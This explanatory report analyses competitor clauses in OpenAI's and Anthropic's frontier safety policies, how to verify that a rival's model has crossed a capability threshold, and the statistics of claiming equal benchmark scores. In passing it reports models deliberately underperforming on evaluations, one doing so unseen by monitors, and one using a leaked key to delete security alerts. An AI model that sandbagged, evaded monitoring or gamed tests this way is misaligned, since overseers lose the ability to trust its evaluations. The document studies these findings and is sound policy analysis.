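# Verifying Claims That a Rival's AI Model Has Already Crossed a Capability Threshold

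## When may a rival's model change what a developer must do?

Companies that build the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI and Anthropic, publish safety policies. These policies state which model abilities would worry the company most, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and what the company will do once a model has them. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, defined in advance, at which such a policy calls for stronger safeguards. Safeguards keep people from misusing or stealing the capability. They include training a model to refuse some requests, running classifiers (smaller programs that screen for misuse), monitoring how customers use the model, and guarding its weights (the numerical parameters that make it up).

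If a rival already sells or gives away a model with the same dangerous ability and weaker safeguards, a developer's caution may do little to make the world safer while slowing the developer down and losing it customers. OpenAI and Anthropic have therefore both written competitor clauses into their policies. These passages let a developer's obligations depend on what other developers' models can do, or on how those developers protect them. A parity claim is a statement that one model is as capable as another, or has already passed the same threshold, and it can trigger a competitor clause.

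The wording of these clauses matters because it is hard to check whether a rival's model has crossed a capability threshold. A doubtful claim leaves a developer's safeguards in place if the developer needs proof before lowering them, but it lets the developer avoid an extra duty of caution if that duty applies only after proof.

### What a threshold is and what crossing one sets off

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, describes features that developers' policies share. These include commitments to halt development if dangerous capabilities emerge before protections are ready, an intention to test models without underestimating their capabilities, and some form of internal and external oversight. METR adds that each policy is unique.

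The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. A model reaches High in cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole attacks against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if, given tools, it can find previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human intervention. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out novel attacks given only a high-level goal. OpenAI chose the thresholds with "severe harm" in mind, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

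Before deployment, a model that the framework covers goes through automated tests. For each test, OpenAI has set in advance a score that would indicate that the model may have reached a threshold. Staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel of OpenAI leaders, reads it and decides that the model has crossed the threshold, that it has not, or that the question needs deeper work such as laboratory studies or testing by human experts. The group weighs all the evidence, and the scores do not automatically determine its decision. If the model is at High, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release, and staff describe them in a Safeguards Report. If the model is at Critical, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, and Version 2 calls for it to halt further development until it has worked out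 what a Critical standard of protection would be.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 8 July 2026, contains four thresholds. They cover known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, misaligned AI systems that could carry out sabotage in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research and development. The threshold for known weapons applies to systems able to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain such weapons and use them, with serious potential for catastrophic damage.

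Anthropic lists two sets of measures for each threshold. The first is its own plan, which it expects to achieve whatever other companies do. For known weapons, the plan is to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, which include classifiers, access controls, security controls, and rewards for people who report ways around the safeguards. The second is a more ambitious set of recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone.

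A claim that a rival "has crossed the cyber threshold" has a definite meaning under OpenAI's policy, but none of Anthropic's four thresholds covers cyberattacks. Anyone who makes or checks a parity claim therefore has to say whose threshold they mean.

A rival's release mostly cannot change the thresholds themselves. OpenAI measures the help that a model gives to would-be weapon makers against the tools available in 2021. Anthropic measures its threshold for novel weapons against a world with "access only to the best AI models as of 2023". So a developer cannot argue that its new model gives a novice no extra help because a rival's chatbot already gives the same help. OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity has no date, so it is less clear whether a bottleneck that a rival's model has removed still counts as "existing". However, OpenAI's general criteria for selecting its categories suggest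 that the 2021 baseline applies here too. Rivals' models mostly matter later, when a developer decides how much protection is needed once a threshold has been crossed.

It also matters whether the rival's model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download, run and modify its parameters, or closed, meaning that outsiders can use it only through interfaces its developer controls, or not at all. Most safeguards depend on the developer's control. A company can monitor or ban the users of a closed model and refuse their requests, but someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can retrain it to stop refusing, with nobody watching. OpenAI accounts for this in its own testing by treating a release of weights as a change that can call for a new assessment, and it gives further training as an example of what testers should then try.

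Under a competitor clause, the case that a dangerous capability is already public is strongest when the rival's model is open-weight. Outsiders can test the model directly, and its developer cannot recall the copies. A closed model with the same capabilities may give the public much less access to them, depending on how well its safeguards hold.

### OpenAI's two routes

The competitor clause proper is section 4.3 of the Preparedness Framework, headed "Marginal risk". It describes a scenario in which another frontier developer develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability and does so without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. OpenAI reasons that this could raise the baseline risk in the world and limit how much its own safeguards can achieve. If it can "rigorously confirm that such a scenario has occurred", it could adjust the safeguards that it requires in that capability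 area, on three conditions:

- OpenAI assesses that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges that it is making the adjustment.
- It keeps its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer", and shares information to validate this claim.

Before it considers the conditions, OpenAI has to confirm that the rival's system has the capability and that the rival's safeguards are not comparable. The second requires a separate inquiry and may need information that only the rival holds. The scenario covers systems that a rival has developed but never released, for which both facts are hardest to establish. OpenAI does not define rigorous confirmation, and the section includes no tests, margin of error, or role for an outside body. Still, to confirm a crossing, OpenAI must show more than that it cannot rule one out.

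The three conditions differ in how much they restrain OpenAI. Outsiders can check the public acknowledgement, but OpenAI itself assesses the overall risk. The restraint imposed by the duty to stay more protective than the rival depends on the rival's own safeguards. If the rival's model is closed and strongly monitored, OpenAI has little room to loosen anything. If the model is open-weight and users can remove every refusal, almost any safeguard would satisfy the duty, and nearly all the restraint would have to come from the assessment of overall risk.

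*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, published soon after version 2, raised a related difficulty. It called the new structure more sensible than the old one and welcomed the attention to models that misbehave inside the company. But it objected that the passages on safeguards "generally don't say anything about level of assurance", so the framework was not much of a commitment. This matters for section 4.3 because, if OpenAI has not stated how certain it must be that its ordinary safeguards work, outsiders have no fixed level against which to measure a reduction.

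Under Section 4.2, a rival's model can also affect whether OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group finds the safeguards for a planned release sufficient. The group considers the baseline risk from other deployments, along with the capability of OpenAI's own model, the associated harms and the effectiveness of the safeguards. It is to assess the baseline risk by reviewing other companies' deployed models that have crossed the thresholds and public evidence of the safeguards applied to them.

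None of the conditions in section 4.3 applies to this step. The group needs only a review, whereas section 4.3 requires rigorous confirmation, and no rule requires OpenAI to keep its protections stronger than the rival's. The two sections can be read as consistent, since section 4.3 governs changes to the required level of safeguards and section 4.2 governs the judgment that a given release meets that level. In practice, though, a panel that finds weaker safeguards "sufficient" because similar models are already on the market reaches much the same result as a panel that formally lowers the requirement.

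Section 4.2 is narrower in that it covers only models others have deployed, so OpenAI cannot use it to count a rival's secret project. Elsewhere, the framework provides a partial check by committing OpenAI to publish its reasoning for major deployments and any decisive context, though it may redact or summarise. If a rival's model was decisive, OpenAI ought to disclose that.

Neither section names a special approver, so the ordinary rules apply. The Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, then OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk. Leadership also appoints the group's members and chair, and can decide without the group's participation. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and require reports, and the board itself may, where necessary, reverse a decision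 or order a different course. An adjustment under section 4.3 would thus need no consent from anyone outside OpenAI's management unless the board stepped in.

### The version now in force

A competitor clause in a voluntary policy can relax only the company's own rules, not duties imposed by statute. OpenAI and Anthropic both address legal requirements in separate documents. OpenAI published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025 and announced it in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). On 28 May 2026 it introduced a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. This is its formal safety framework under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the public summary of its safety framework under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a set of rules tied to the EU's AI Act. OpenAI (2026) wrote in introducing it that the Preparedness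 Framework remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI announced on 18 August 2026 that its Preparedness Framework, most of which dates back to December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. OpenAI made the announcement because one of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a test, and because it had found signs that its upcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI named both developments that day in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*.

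The rewrite does not seem to have led to a published successor, so version 2 of the framework (April 2025), with sections 4.2 and 4.3 as described, appears to be the latest published text. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, designated Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level and linked to version 2 as the standard it had applied, although OpenAI had said in version 2 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical. OpenAI's working rules have plainly changed since version 2, however. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), dated 18 November, describes new processes, including safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) and a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. It still includes the Safety Advisory Group and the board's committee.

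If OpenAI used section 4.3, it would have to acknowledge the adjustment, which should leave a public record. The changes it has described since the summer of 2026 have instead tightened its precautions. In November, it said it had strengthened safeguards and alignment requirements since July, paused some internal training, and held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Use of section 4.2 would be harder to spot, because a rival's model would be one of several considerations in an internal judgment.

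### Anthropic's rules on marginal risk and on competitors

In February 2026, Anthropic rebuilt its policy around the problem of rivals with version 3.0. Under earlier versions, it had committed to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable absolute level, whether or not other developers did the same. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and includes two sets of rules for the gap between them.

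One concerns marginal risk analysis, an argument that a model adds little risk because other available models already pose it. Anthropic's own definition speaks of risks "unavoidably" posed by other AI systems, a word that carries some weight, since a danger which rivals could still contain is arguably not unavoidable. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on the dangers of its models and the state of its protections. Suppose it finds that the absolute risk which systems like its own impose across the industry is high, and it justifies going ahead partly by marginal risk analysis. It must then address four further matters in the report:

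- how the capabilities and protections of its current and future models compare with those of relevant competitors, so far as it knows;
- what part these comparisons played in its assessment of the risk;
- what benefits, if any, come from keeping its models available or advancing the frontier;
- what it did to raise public awareness of the risks and to encourage regulation.

Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when it believes a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the total. This rules out citing a rival's model to avoid saying how large the danger is.

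Anthropic's approval rule is stricter than OpenAI's. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, ordinarily approve a Risk Report. If marginal risk analysis plays a major role in a decision to move forward, the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate governance body, must also explicitly approve the report. The duty to explain applies at a lower threshold, when the decision rests "partly" on such an argument. Anthropic does not specify who judges whether the analysis played a "major" role or what standard of proof the comparison must meet. The report must include what Anthropic knows about its competitors, which may be little.

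Anthropic must get a full external review of a Risk Report, including any reasoning about rivals, only when the report covers a "highly capable" model and its public version omits information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important. The Trust can also request a review. The reviewer receives the report with minimal redactions and comments publicly on the strength of its reasoning.

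The other set of rules, Appendix A, contains three commitments about competitors. Two of them apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those past Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research. A model crosses that threshold if it could fully replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost (within a factor of five). It also crosses the threshold if the rate of AI progress has doubled, plausibly in large part because of automation, and there are signs that progress would accelerate further.

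The first commitment applies when Anthropic has developed, or will imminently develop, a highly capable model and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". Anthropic will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and deployment as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The second applies when Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors who have such a model, or soon will, can make strong arguments that they have contained the risk. Anthropic will then match or exceed their overall level of risk reduction, and delay until it can. The third, which Anthropic calls general upleveling, applies when a competitor has adopted a protection that is significantly better than Anthropic's and that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost. Anthropic will then make a significant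 effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

All three commitments add to Anthropic's duties when the evidence about rivals is good, and none lowers a safeguard. Under Appendix A, a parity claim can keep a duty from arising or end an existing one.

### Where doubt leaves each developer

The table sets the rules side by side for the case in which the evidence about a rival is unclear.

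| Rule | Evidence required | Result if the evidence is unclear | Who approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, section 4.3 | Rigorous confirmation that a rival has a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | Safeguards stay where they are | Leadership, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice; the board can reverse |
| OpenAI, section 4.2 | A review of others' deployed models and public evidence of their safeguards | The Safety Advisory Group uses its judgment | As for section 4.3 |
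| Anthropic, marginal risk analysis | What Anthropic knows about its competitors; no standard of proof | The argument remains open, with the uncertainty on show | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; also Board and Trust if its role is major |
| Anthropic, Appendix A, in the lead | Clear evidence that no competitor is close | No promise to delay | No special rule |
| Anthropic, Appendix A, competitors with strong safety | Strong evidence about every relevant competitor | No promise to match them | No special rule |

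Suppose a company announces a model equal to the best in the world, publishes a few scores and gives outsiders no access. Under section 4.3, OpenAI would have to find out much more before it could act on the announcement. The burden of proof lies with whoever wants weaker safeguards. This does no harm if the claim is false, but if it is true and OpenAI cannot confirm it, OpenAI keeps spending money on safeguards that may by then achieve less.

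A rival's announcement that its model has crossed a capability threshold could release Anthropic from its promise to delay. The promise applies only if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will *soon* have a highly capable model. A plausible announcement makes such evidence hard to get, even if nobody can verify it and the rival has not crossed the threshold. Once a delay has begun, Anthropic can end it without clear evidence if it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The burden of proof therefore falls on the case for caution, and it is hard to meet because outsiders cannot easily see whether a rival's systems can replace its research staff or have doubled its pace.

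The two promises about highly capable models also leave a gap. If one rival is close behind Anthropic and outsiders cannot judge its safety practices, Anthropic has neither a clear lead nor strong evidence that all competitors are careful, so neither promise applies. Anthropic concedes much of this. It calls the commitments "necessarily high-level and limited" and expects that in many cases it will lack the information to determine whether a scenario applies. It also says it remains free to take cautionary action in other circumstances and would strongly consider a pause, but outsiders could not easily show that Anthropic had broken this statement of intent.

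Anthropic's policy is not looser than OpenAI's in every respect. Its protections against known chemical and biological weapons are part of the plan it follows regardless of what other developers do, and it undertakes to keep them at least as robust over time. OpenAI's section 4.3 applies to every category it tracks, including biological weapons, so a confirmed crossing by a careless rival could in principle lead OpenAI to lower its protections against a novice weapon maker. No clause in Anthropic's policy provides for that, though Anthropic could change the policy, which it has revised four times since the February rewrite.

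### The case for such clauses and the case against

Anthropic defends its approach with an argument about collective action. It argues that the risk to society depends on what all developers do. If one developer paused to build protections while others trained and released models without strong ones, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

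The argument that a careful developer should continue because of its rivals holds only if those rivals are close and the developer's absence from the frontier would make matters worse than its presence. A claim that a rival has reached parity bears only on the first condition. If that claim is mistaken, the argument fails, because a developer with a long lead can stop without letting a rival set the pace.

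The objection to such clauses is that they can start a race to the bottom, in which each company cites another's weak safeguards to justify loosening its own. OpenAI included the condition that its safeguards stay "more protective" than the rival's to prevent this. The condition would work rather well if every developer had it. Two developers cannot each be more protective than the other, so a chain of mutual adjustments would stall quickly. But one careless company with a High-level model and no such rule would let all the others loosen their safeguards at once, provided they can confirm the model's capability and the company's poor safeguards.

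Developers have a considerable incentive to find such a company, because safeguards cost money. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring of its most capable models adds roughly 20 percent to the computing used by the work it monitors, and that OpenAI now requires it for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on models at or above the level of one called Sol. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI says its September pause in training and evaluation came "at a real competitive cost", and that it increasingly makes consequential safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". Section 4.3 depends on that comparison, so by its own account OpenAI often lacks one of the two facts it would have to confirm, even when a rival's capability is beyond dispute.

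## What has to be shown before a rival counts as over the threshold?

An announcement that a rival "is already there" usually rests on one fact, most often a test score. A developer that wants to rely on the announcement needs four things to be true, and any of them can be false while the others hold:

- Capability: the rival's model can do what the threshold describes.
- Availability: the people whose misuse the threshold is about can get hold of the model and run it.
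- Safeguards: the model lacks protections comparable to the developer's own.
- Duration: the other three will stay true for as long as the developer relies on them.

The competitor clause in OpenAI's framework mentions only capability and safeguards. Whether attackers can use the rival's model, and for how long, also matters because of the condition that a change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. If would-be attackers cannot use that model, or will lose access to it next month, a developer that loosens its own safeguards gives them a capability they would not otherwise have.

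### Where the four parts come apart

GPT-6 Astra meets the capability condition but largely fails the availability condition. OpenAI designated Astra Critical on 1 September 2026 and released it widely two days later, but opened its advanced cybersecurity work only to a small group of testers. Access for defenders was to follow through a programme called Daybreak Blue. OpenAI's published exploit-writing results come from Astra with Daybreak Blue access, while ordinary customers get a more restricted configuration.

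A competitor that cited the designation as proof that Critical cyber capability was on the open market would therefore be right that Astra has the capability but mostly wrong that it is openly available. The exception is jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's refusals, which may still work. On OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A persistent attacker may therefore get some help from Astra, but much less than a customer with full access.

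The opposite case is an open-weight model whose abilities nobody has established. Availability, safeguards and duration are easy to show, but they do not put the rival over the threshold if the model cannot do what the threshold describes.

Availability also depends on whom a threshold concerns. OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical weapons concerns novices, whom OpenAI defines as people with a basic relevant technical background. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons concerns a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. Such a team could run a very large open-weight model that needs expensive servers, but the same model could be of little use to a novice working alone. Some thresholds also cover the model's own actions. OpenAI requires safeguards for Critical cyber capability partly because the model might attack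 systems without authorisation, and a rival's unreleased model could do that from inside the rival's own network.

It is easier to show that a rival's safeguards are weak than that they are strong, because a working jailbreak proves that a safeguard can be beaten, while a failed attack may only show that the attacker did not try hard enough. The choice of attacks can also bias a comparison. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports lower refusal rates for two older models on one set of jailbreak prompts, and explains that this was expected because the prompts had been designed to defeat earlier models. A developer could make its own safeguards look better than they are by testing both its own model and a rival's with attacks tuned to the rival's.

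Announcements most often leave out how long the claim holds. A rival can tighten its safeguards, withdraw a closed model or widen access to it, as OpenAI plans to do with Astra's cyber abilities. A developer can also revise its view of a model. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under its stricter ASL-3 protections, it said it might remove or adjust them if it concluded the model had not passed the relevant threshold.

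The definitions also change. In 2025, Anthropic's threshold covered models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training with "obtaining, producing, or deploying" chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The current wording drops radiological and nuclear weapons, requires help with deploying the weapons as well as making or obtaining them, and sets a minimum for the damage they could do. A model could have crossed the older threshold without crossing the newer one, so anyone claiming parity has to name the version of the policy as well as the company.

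### Why an equal score is not a crossing

OpenAI's thresholds describe what someone could do with a model, such as automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Its tests measure performance on smaller tasks, which the company treats as signs of those abilities. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published in February for a coding model, explains how the company connects the two in cybersecurity.

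OpenAI examined past cyber incidents that involved severe harm and found that each had required three skills: discovering advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently enough to scale the damage or avoid detection. It tests discovery with professional capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into a prepared system and retrieve a hidden string. It tests end-to-end automation with Cyber Range, a set of emulated networks, and consistency with CVE-Bench, a public set of real flaws in web applications.

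OpenAI lists the shortcomings of all three tests. Capture-the-flag challenges have pre-scripted attack paths. CVE-Bench covers only web applications, whose flaws matter less to an attacker than those in operating systems. Cyber Range networks have no defenders to notice and disrupt the model, and they contain fewer distractions than a network that people have used for years. OpenAI concludes that excelling on all three tests is "necessary but not sufficient" for High capability. So a rival's model that matched GPT-5.3-Codex on every test would have met a necessary condition but might still fall short of High capability.

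Matching it on some of the tests would show even less. GPT-5.3-Codex did no better than its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, on the capture-the-flag challenges, and scored 90 percent on CVE-Bench to the older model's 87 percent. Yet OpenAI treated only the newer model as High in cybersecurity, because the older one had not shown enough consistency. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, ran its own challenges on both models and on GPT-5.2 Thinking, a general-purpose model that OpenAI also had not treated as High.

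| Test | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Cyber Range, scenarios passed | 47% (no result for four of the 15 scenarios, which count as not passed) | 53% | 80% |
| Irregular, simulated network attacks | 100% | 68% | 86% |
| Irregular, vulnerability research and exploitation | 80% | 75% | 72% |
| Irregular, evading detection | 53% | 52% | 53% |
| Treated by OpenAI as High in cybersecurity | No | No | Yes, as a precaution |

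On Irregular's challenges, GPT-5.2 Thinking equalled or beat GPT-5.3-Codex, the model that OpenAI treated as High. This may be partly because Irregular did not run all the models in the same software. But an outsider with only these three sets of scores would have had no reason to put GPT-5.3-Codex in a higher class, and could have declared "parity with a High model" for a model that OpenAI had judged to be below High. OpenAI may have misjudged the older models, but the scores could not show whether it had.

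In biology, too, a rival could claim to match expert scientists or admit to trailing them, depending on which test result it quoted. OpenAI gave its models two tests of troubleshooting laboratory work. Every model beat the median expert score of 22.1 percent on a set of 350 unpublished virology questions, but none reached the median expert score of 42 percent on a test of repairing errors in published laboratory protocols. Neither test directly measures whether a novice could make a weapon with a model's help, which researchers can study only in trials with human participants.

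### Confirmed crossings and precautions

Developers often strengthen safeguards before they know that a model has crossed a threshold. The *ChatGPT agent system card* says that OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can carry out tasks online, as High in biology and chemistry without "definitive evidence" that it could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. OpenAI gave the same explanation for gpt-5-thinking. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. It had passed the warning scores on all three tests, so OpenAI could not rule out that it was over the threshold.

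Anthropic's policy at the time of Claude Opus 4 required this kind of caution. Stronger protections were mandatory for any model that had reached a threshold, and for any model that Anthropic had not yet determined to be sufficiently far below one. Anthropic activated ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 before deciding whether the model needed them, partly to gain experience running them.

A precautionary approach is sensible when a developer is judging its own model. A false alarm costs money and annoys some users, while a missed crossing could help someone kill a great many people. NTI's *Risky Business* praised OpenAI's handling of ChatGPT agent for this reason and called the approach essential. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* of GPT-5.3-Codex described High as a "conservative deployment posture" that warning scores can trigger. It added that the model had completed none of the scenarios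 in CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks.

Astra illustrates the difference between being unable to rule out a capability and finding that a model has it. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), a few days of internal evaluations, together with expert assessments, led the company to conclude that it "cannot rule out" Critical capability. In response, it paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls, but it did not say that Astra had crossed the threshold.

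The designation of 1 September was based on more evidence. Astra had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. OpenAI was concerned that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in the Chrome browser, that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, and during the test it found and used two previously unreported flaws.

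Experts then directed Astra at a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, it built a chain of exploits that ran commands on the host computer when someone opened a web page. In the operating system, it went from an ordinary user's rights to full control. These results match the threshold's wording much more closely than any benchmark score does, but not completely. The threshold refers to "many" hardened critical systems and OpenAI has described only a few, so outsiders have to trust the company's judgment about the rest.

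Between 7 August and 1 September, a rival could truthfully have said that its model matched one that OpenAI was treating with Critical-level caution. This would not have shown that the rival's model was Critical, because OpenAI had not yet found that its own model was. Matching a model that its developer has classified only as a precaution shows at most that the rival's model may also be over the threshold.

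A developer could argue that its model adds little risk even if no one knows whether that model or a rival's is over the threshold, provided the two are equally capable. Suppose the developer has classed its own model as High only as a precaution. Its safeguards matter only if the model is in fact over the threshold, and in that case the rival's model is over it too.

This argument works if the models are equal in the abilities the threshold describes. But a developer says it "cannot rule out" a crossing because its tests do not settle whether its model has those abilities. Two models can score the same on tests of web flaws and emulated networks but perform very differently against a defended target. The argument also does not satisfy OpenAI's competitor clause, which requires confirmation that the rival's system has High or Critical capability.

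If "cannot rule out" were enough for a rival's model, the claim would be very easy to make. Outsiders can rarely rule out a capability in a closed model they cannot test, and the less the rival published, the harder it would be to rule out that its model had crossed the threshold. A lack of information would then become a reason to loosen safeguards. A developer that wanted to use the clause would also have a reason to test the rival's model lightly, since thorough testing might show that it fell short.

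### What a success proves and what a failure proves

A success in a test is stronger evidence about a model's ability than a failure. If a model breaks into a system once under fair conditions, it can break into that system. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may not have drawn the ability out. OpenAI's framework therefore treats any one-time attempt at elicitation (drawing out a model's full ability) as a lower bound on what could emerge in real use. In Cyber Range, OpenAI counts a scenario as passed if the model succeeds at least once in 16 trials.

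A model can fail a test for reasons other than inability. GPT-5.2 Thinking seemed to do worse than its peers on questions about the practical know-how behind biological weapons, but it declined to answer fully in 30 percent of cases, compared with 0.1 percent for GPT-5.2-Codex. In Irregular's tests, GPT-5.3-Codex often gave up or asked for hints, against its instructions, and the testers had to get it going again. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes underperformed deliberately on questions about biology or chemistry. In some cases its written reasoning mentioned avoiding restrictions on its deployment. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra reports that when testers pushed the model to do badly in evaluations, it could do so without the company's monitors noticing. Testers' effort also varies widely, and a half-hearted test will produce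 failures regardless of what the model can do.

Successes need checking too. A model may have seen the answers in training, which is why OpenAI built its new set of V8 flaws, or it may have taken a shortcut. In one Cyber Range scenario, GPT-5.3-Codex was supposed to evade a network's detection system. It triggered too many alerts, but then found a key that the test's designers had accidentally left in a log, used it to delete the alerts, and finished the task. After OpenAI removed the key, the model failed. In another scenario, the model also used an unintended route, but it found the intended one after OpenAI repaired the test. OpenAI could tell whether the model needed the shortcut by repairing each test and running it again. No comparably simple check can establish that a model that failed would always fail.

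Failing a test can still be evidence that a model is below the threshold. OpenAI, for example, judged that its tests were enough to rule out High capability in AI self-improvement for GPT-5.3-Codex. The evidence is good when a model fails by a wide margin on tasks that the dangerous ability would require, after testers have put in serious effort. A narrow failure in a brief test by someone unfamiliar with the model is not good evidence.

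When OpenAI decides whether its own models have crossed a threshold, it counts refusals as successes so that they do not hide a model's abilities. This rule is cautious for a developer's own models, but it would be lax for a rival's, because it would credit the rival with abilities it had never shown. The developer could then use those supposed abilities to justify lowering its own safeguards. For a rival, only demonstrated successes should count.

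### Why "no significant difference" does not mean equal

Most parity claims rest on a comparison of scores. The scores are rarely identical, so people often say that two models show "no significant difference". A significance test assumes the models are equal and rejects that assumption only if the data would be surprising under it. With very few tasks, almost no result is surprising enough, so a tester can find "no significant difference" between two quite different models.

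An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The tester first fixes an equivalence margin, the largest gap that will still count as "the same". The usual method is to run two one-sided tests, one against the assumption that the first model is better by at least the margin and one against the assumption that the second is. The tester may call the models equivalent only if the data reject both assumptions. With the usual 5 percent error rate for each test, this amounts to checking that the 90 percent confidence interval for the gap, the range of true gaps reasonably compatible with the results, lies entirely within the margin.

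Take an invented example. A developer's model solves 40 of 70 tasks and a rival's model solves 38, so their success rates are 57.1 and 54.3 percent. The gap is 2.9 points. For the moment, treat the two sets of results as independent. The standard error of the gap, which measures how much it would vary by chance, is then

√(0.571 × 0.429 / 70 + 0.543 × 0.457 / 70) ≈ 0.084, or 8.4 points.

The 90 percent interval extends 1.645 standard errors, or 13.8 points, either side of the gap, from about −11 to +17. An ordinary significance test finds no significant difference, with a p-value of about 0.73. But if the tester had set an equivalence margin of 10 points, the models would fail the equivalence test, because the developer's model could be better by as much as 17 points. Even if both models had scored 39, they would fail, since the interval would run from about −14 to +14. Seventy tasks are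 too few to show equivalence within 10 points in this way.

If the success rates held, each model would need at least about 260 tasks for the interval to fit inside the margin. Because rates vary from one test to the next, a tester who wanted an 80 percent chance of passing would need about 600 tasks per model.

Paired analysis can reduce the uncertainty when both models attempt the same tasks. Tasks that both solve or both fail give no evidence about which model is stronger, so the uncertainty comes only from the tasks on which they differ. If the models' successes were unrelated, they would differ on about 34 of the 70 tasks. Usually the same tasks are hard for both models, so they differ on fewer.

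| Design | 90% interval for the gap, in points | Inside a 10-point margin? |
|---|---|---|
| 70 tasks each, results treated as independent | −11 to +17 | No |
| About 260 tasks each, same success rates | −4 to +10 | Only just |
| Same 70 tasks, models differ on 12 | −5 to +11 | No |
| Same 70 tasks, models differ on 8 | −4 to +9.5 | Yes |

In the last row, the developer's model solves five tasks that the rival's fails, and the rival's solves three that the developer's fails. The formula is only approximate with so few disagreements, so a careful tester would use an exact method. Paired analysis requires the results for each task, so someone who has only the two published totals cannot do it.

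Under a competitor clause, a developer that argues that its own model adds little risk has to show that the rival's model is not much weaker. A stronger rival model only helps the argument. The upper end of the interval, where the developer's model is ahead, therefore matters more than the lower end, and in the first row it is the end that goes furthest past the margin.

Many real tests of dangerous abilities are smaller than the one in the example. OpenAI's new V8 set has 20 flaws, Cyber Range has 15 scenarios, and OpenAI ran 34 of CVE-Bench's 40 challenges. With 20 tasks, one attempt at each and scores near 50 percent, the independent interval would extend about 26 points either side of the gap. Repeated attempts reduce run-to-run variation but do not make up for having few tasks. Scores near 100 percent give narrower intervals, but a test that both models solve completely cannot show how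 far apart they are on harder tasks.

Testers also need to justify the margin by the harm in question, because a 10-point difference may be trivial on one test and decisive on another. GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, scored 87 and 90 percent on CVE-Bench, so a tester with enough tasks and a 10-point margin could well have declared them equivalent. OpenAI saw that small gap as a potential indicator of High capability, because the newer model made slightly fewer errors and the older one had fallen short on consistency.

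## Do developers' claims to match the frontier hold up when others test them?

Outside testers have only partly confirmed developers' claims to match the frontier. The best-documented cases concern open-weight models from Chinese companies. These models did about as well as their developers' scores suggested on familiar public tests of science and mathematics, but on unpublished programming tasks they fell well behind the American models they appeared to match.

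### DeepSeek V4 Pro

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a preview of V4 Pro in April 2026. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company compared the model's scores with those of leading closed models. On the 21 tests with scores for both V4 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, V4 Pro won eight and lost 13, nine of them by less than three points.

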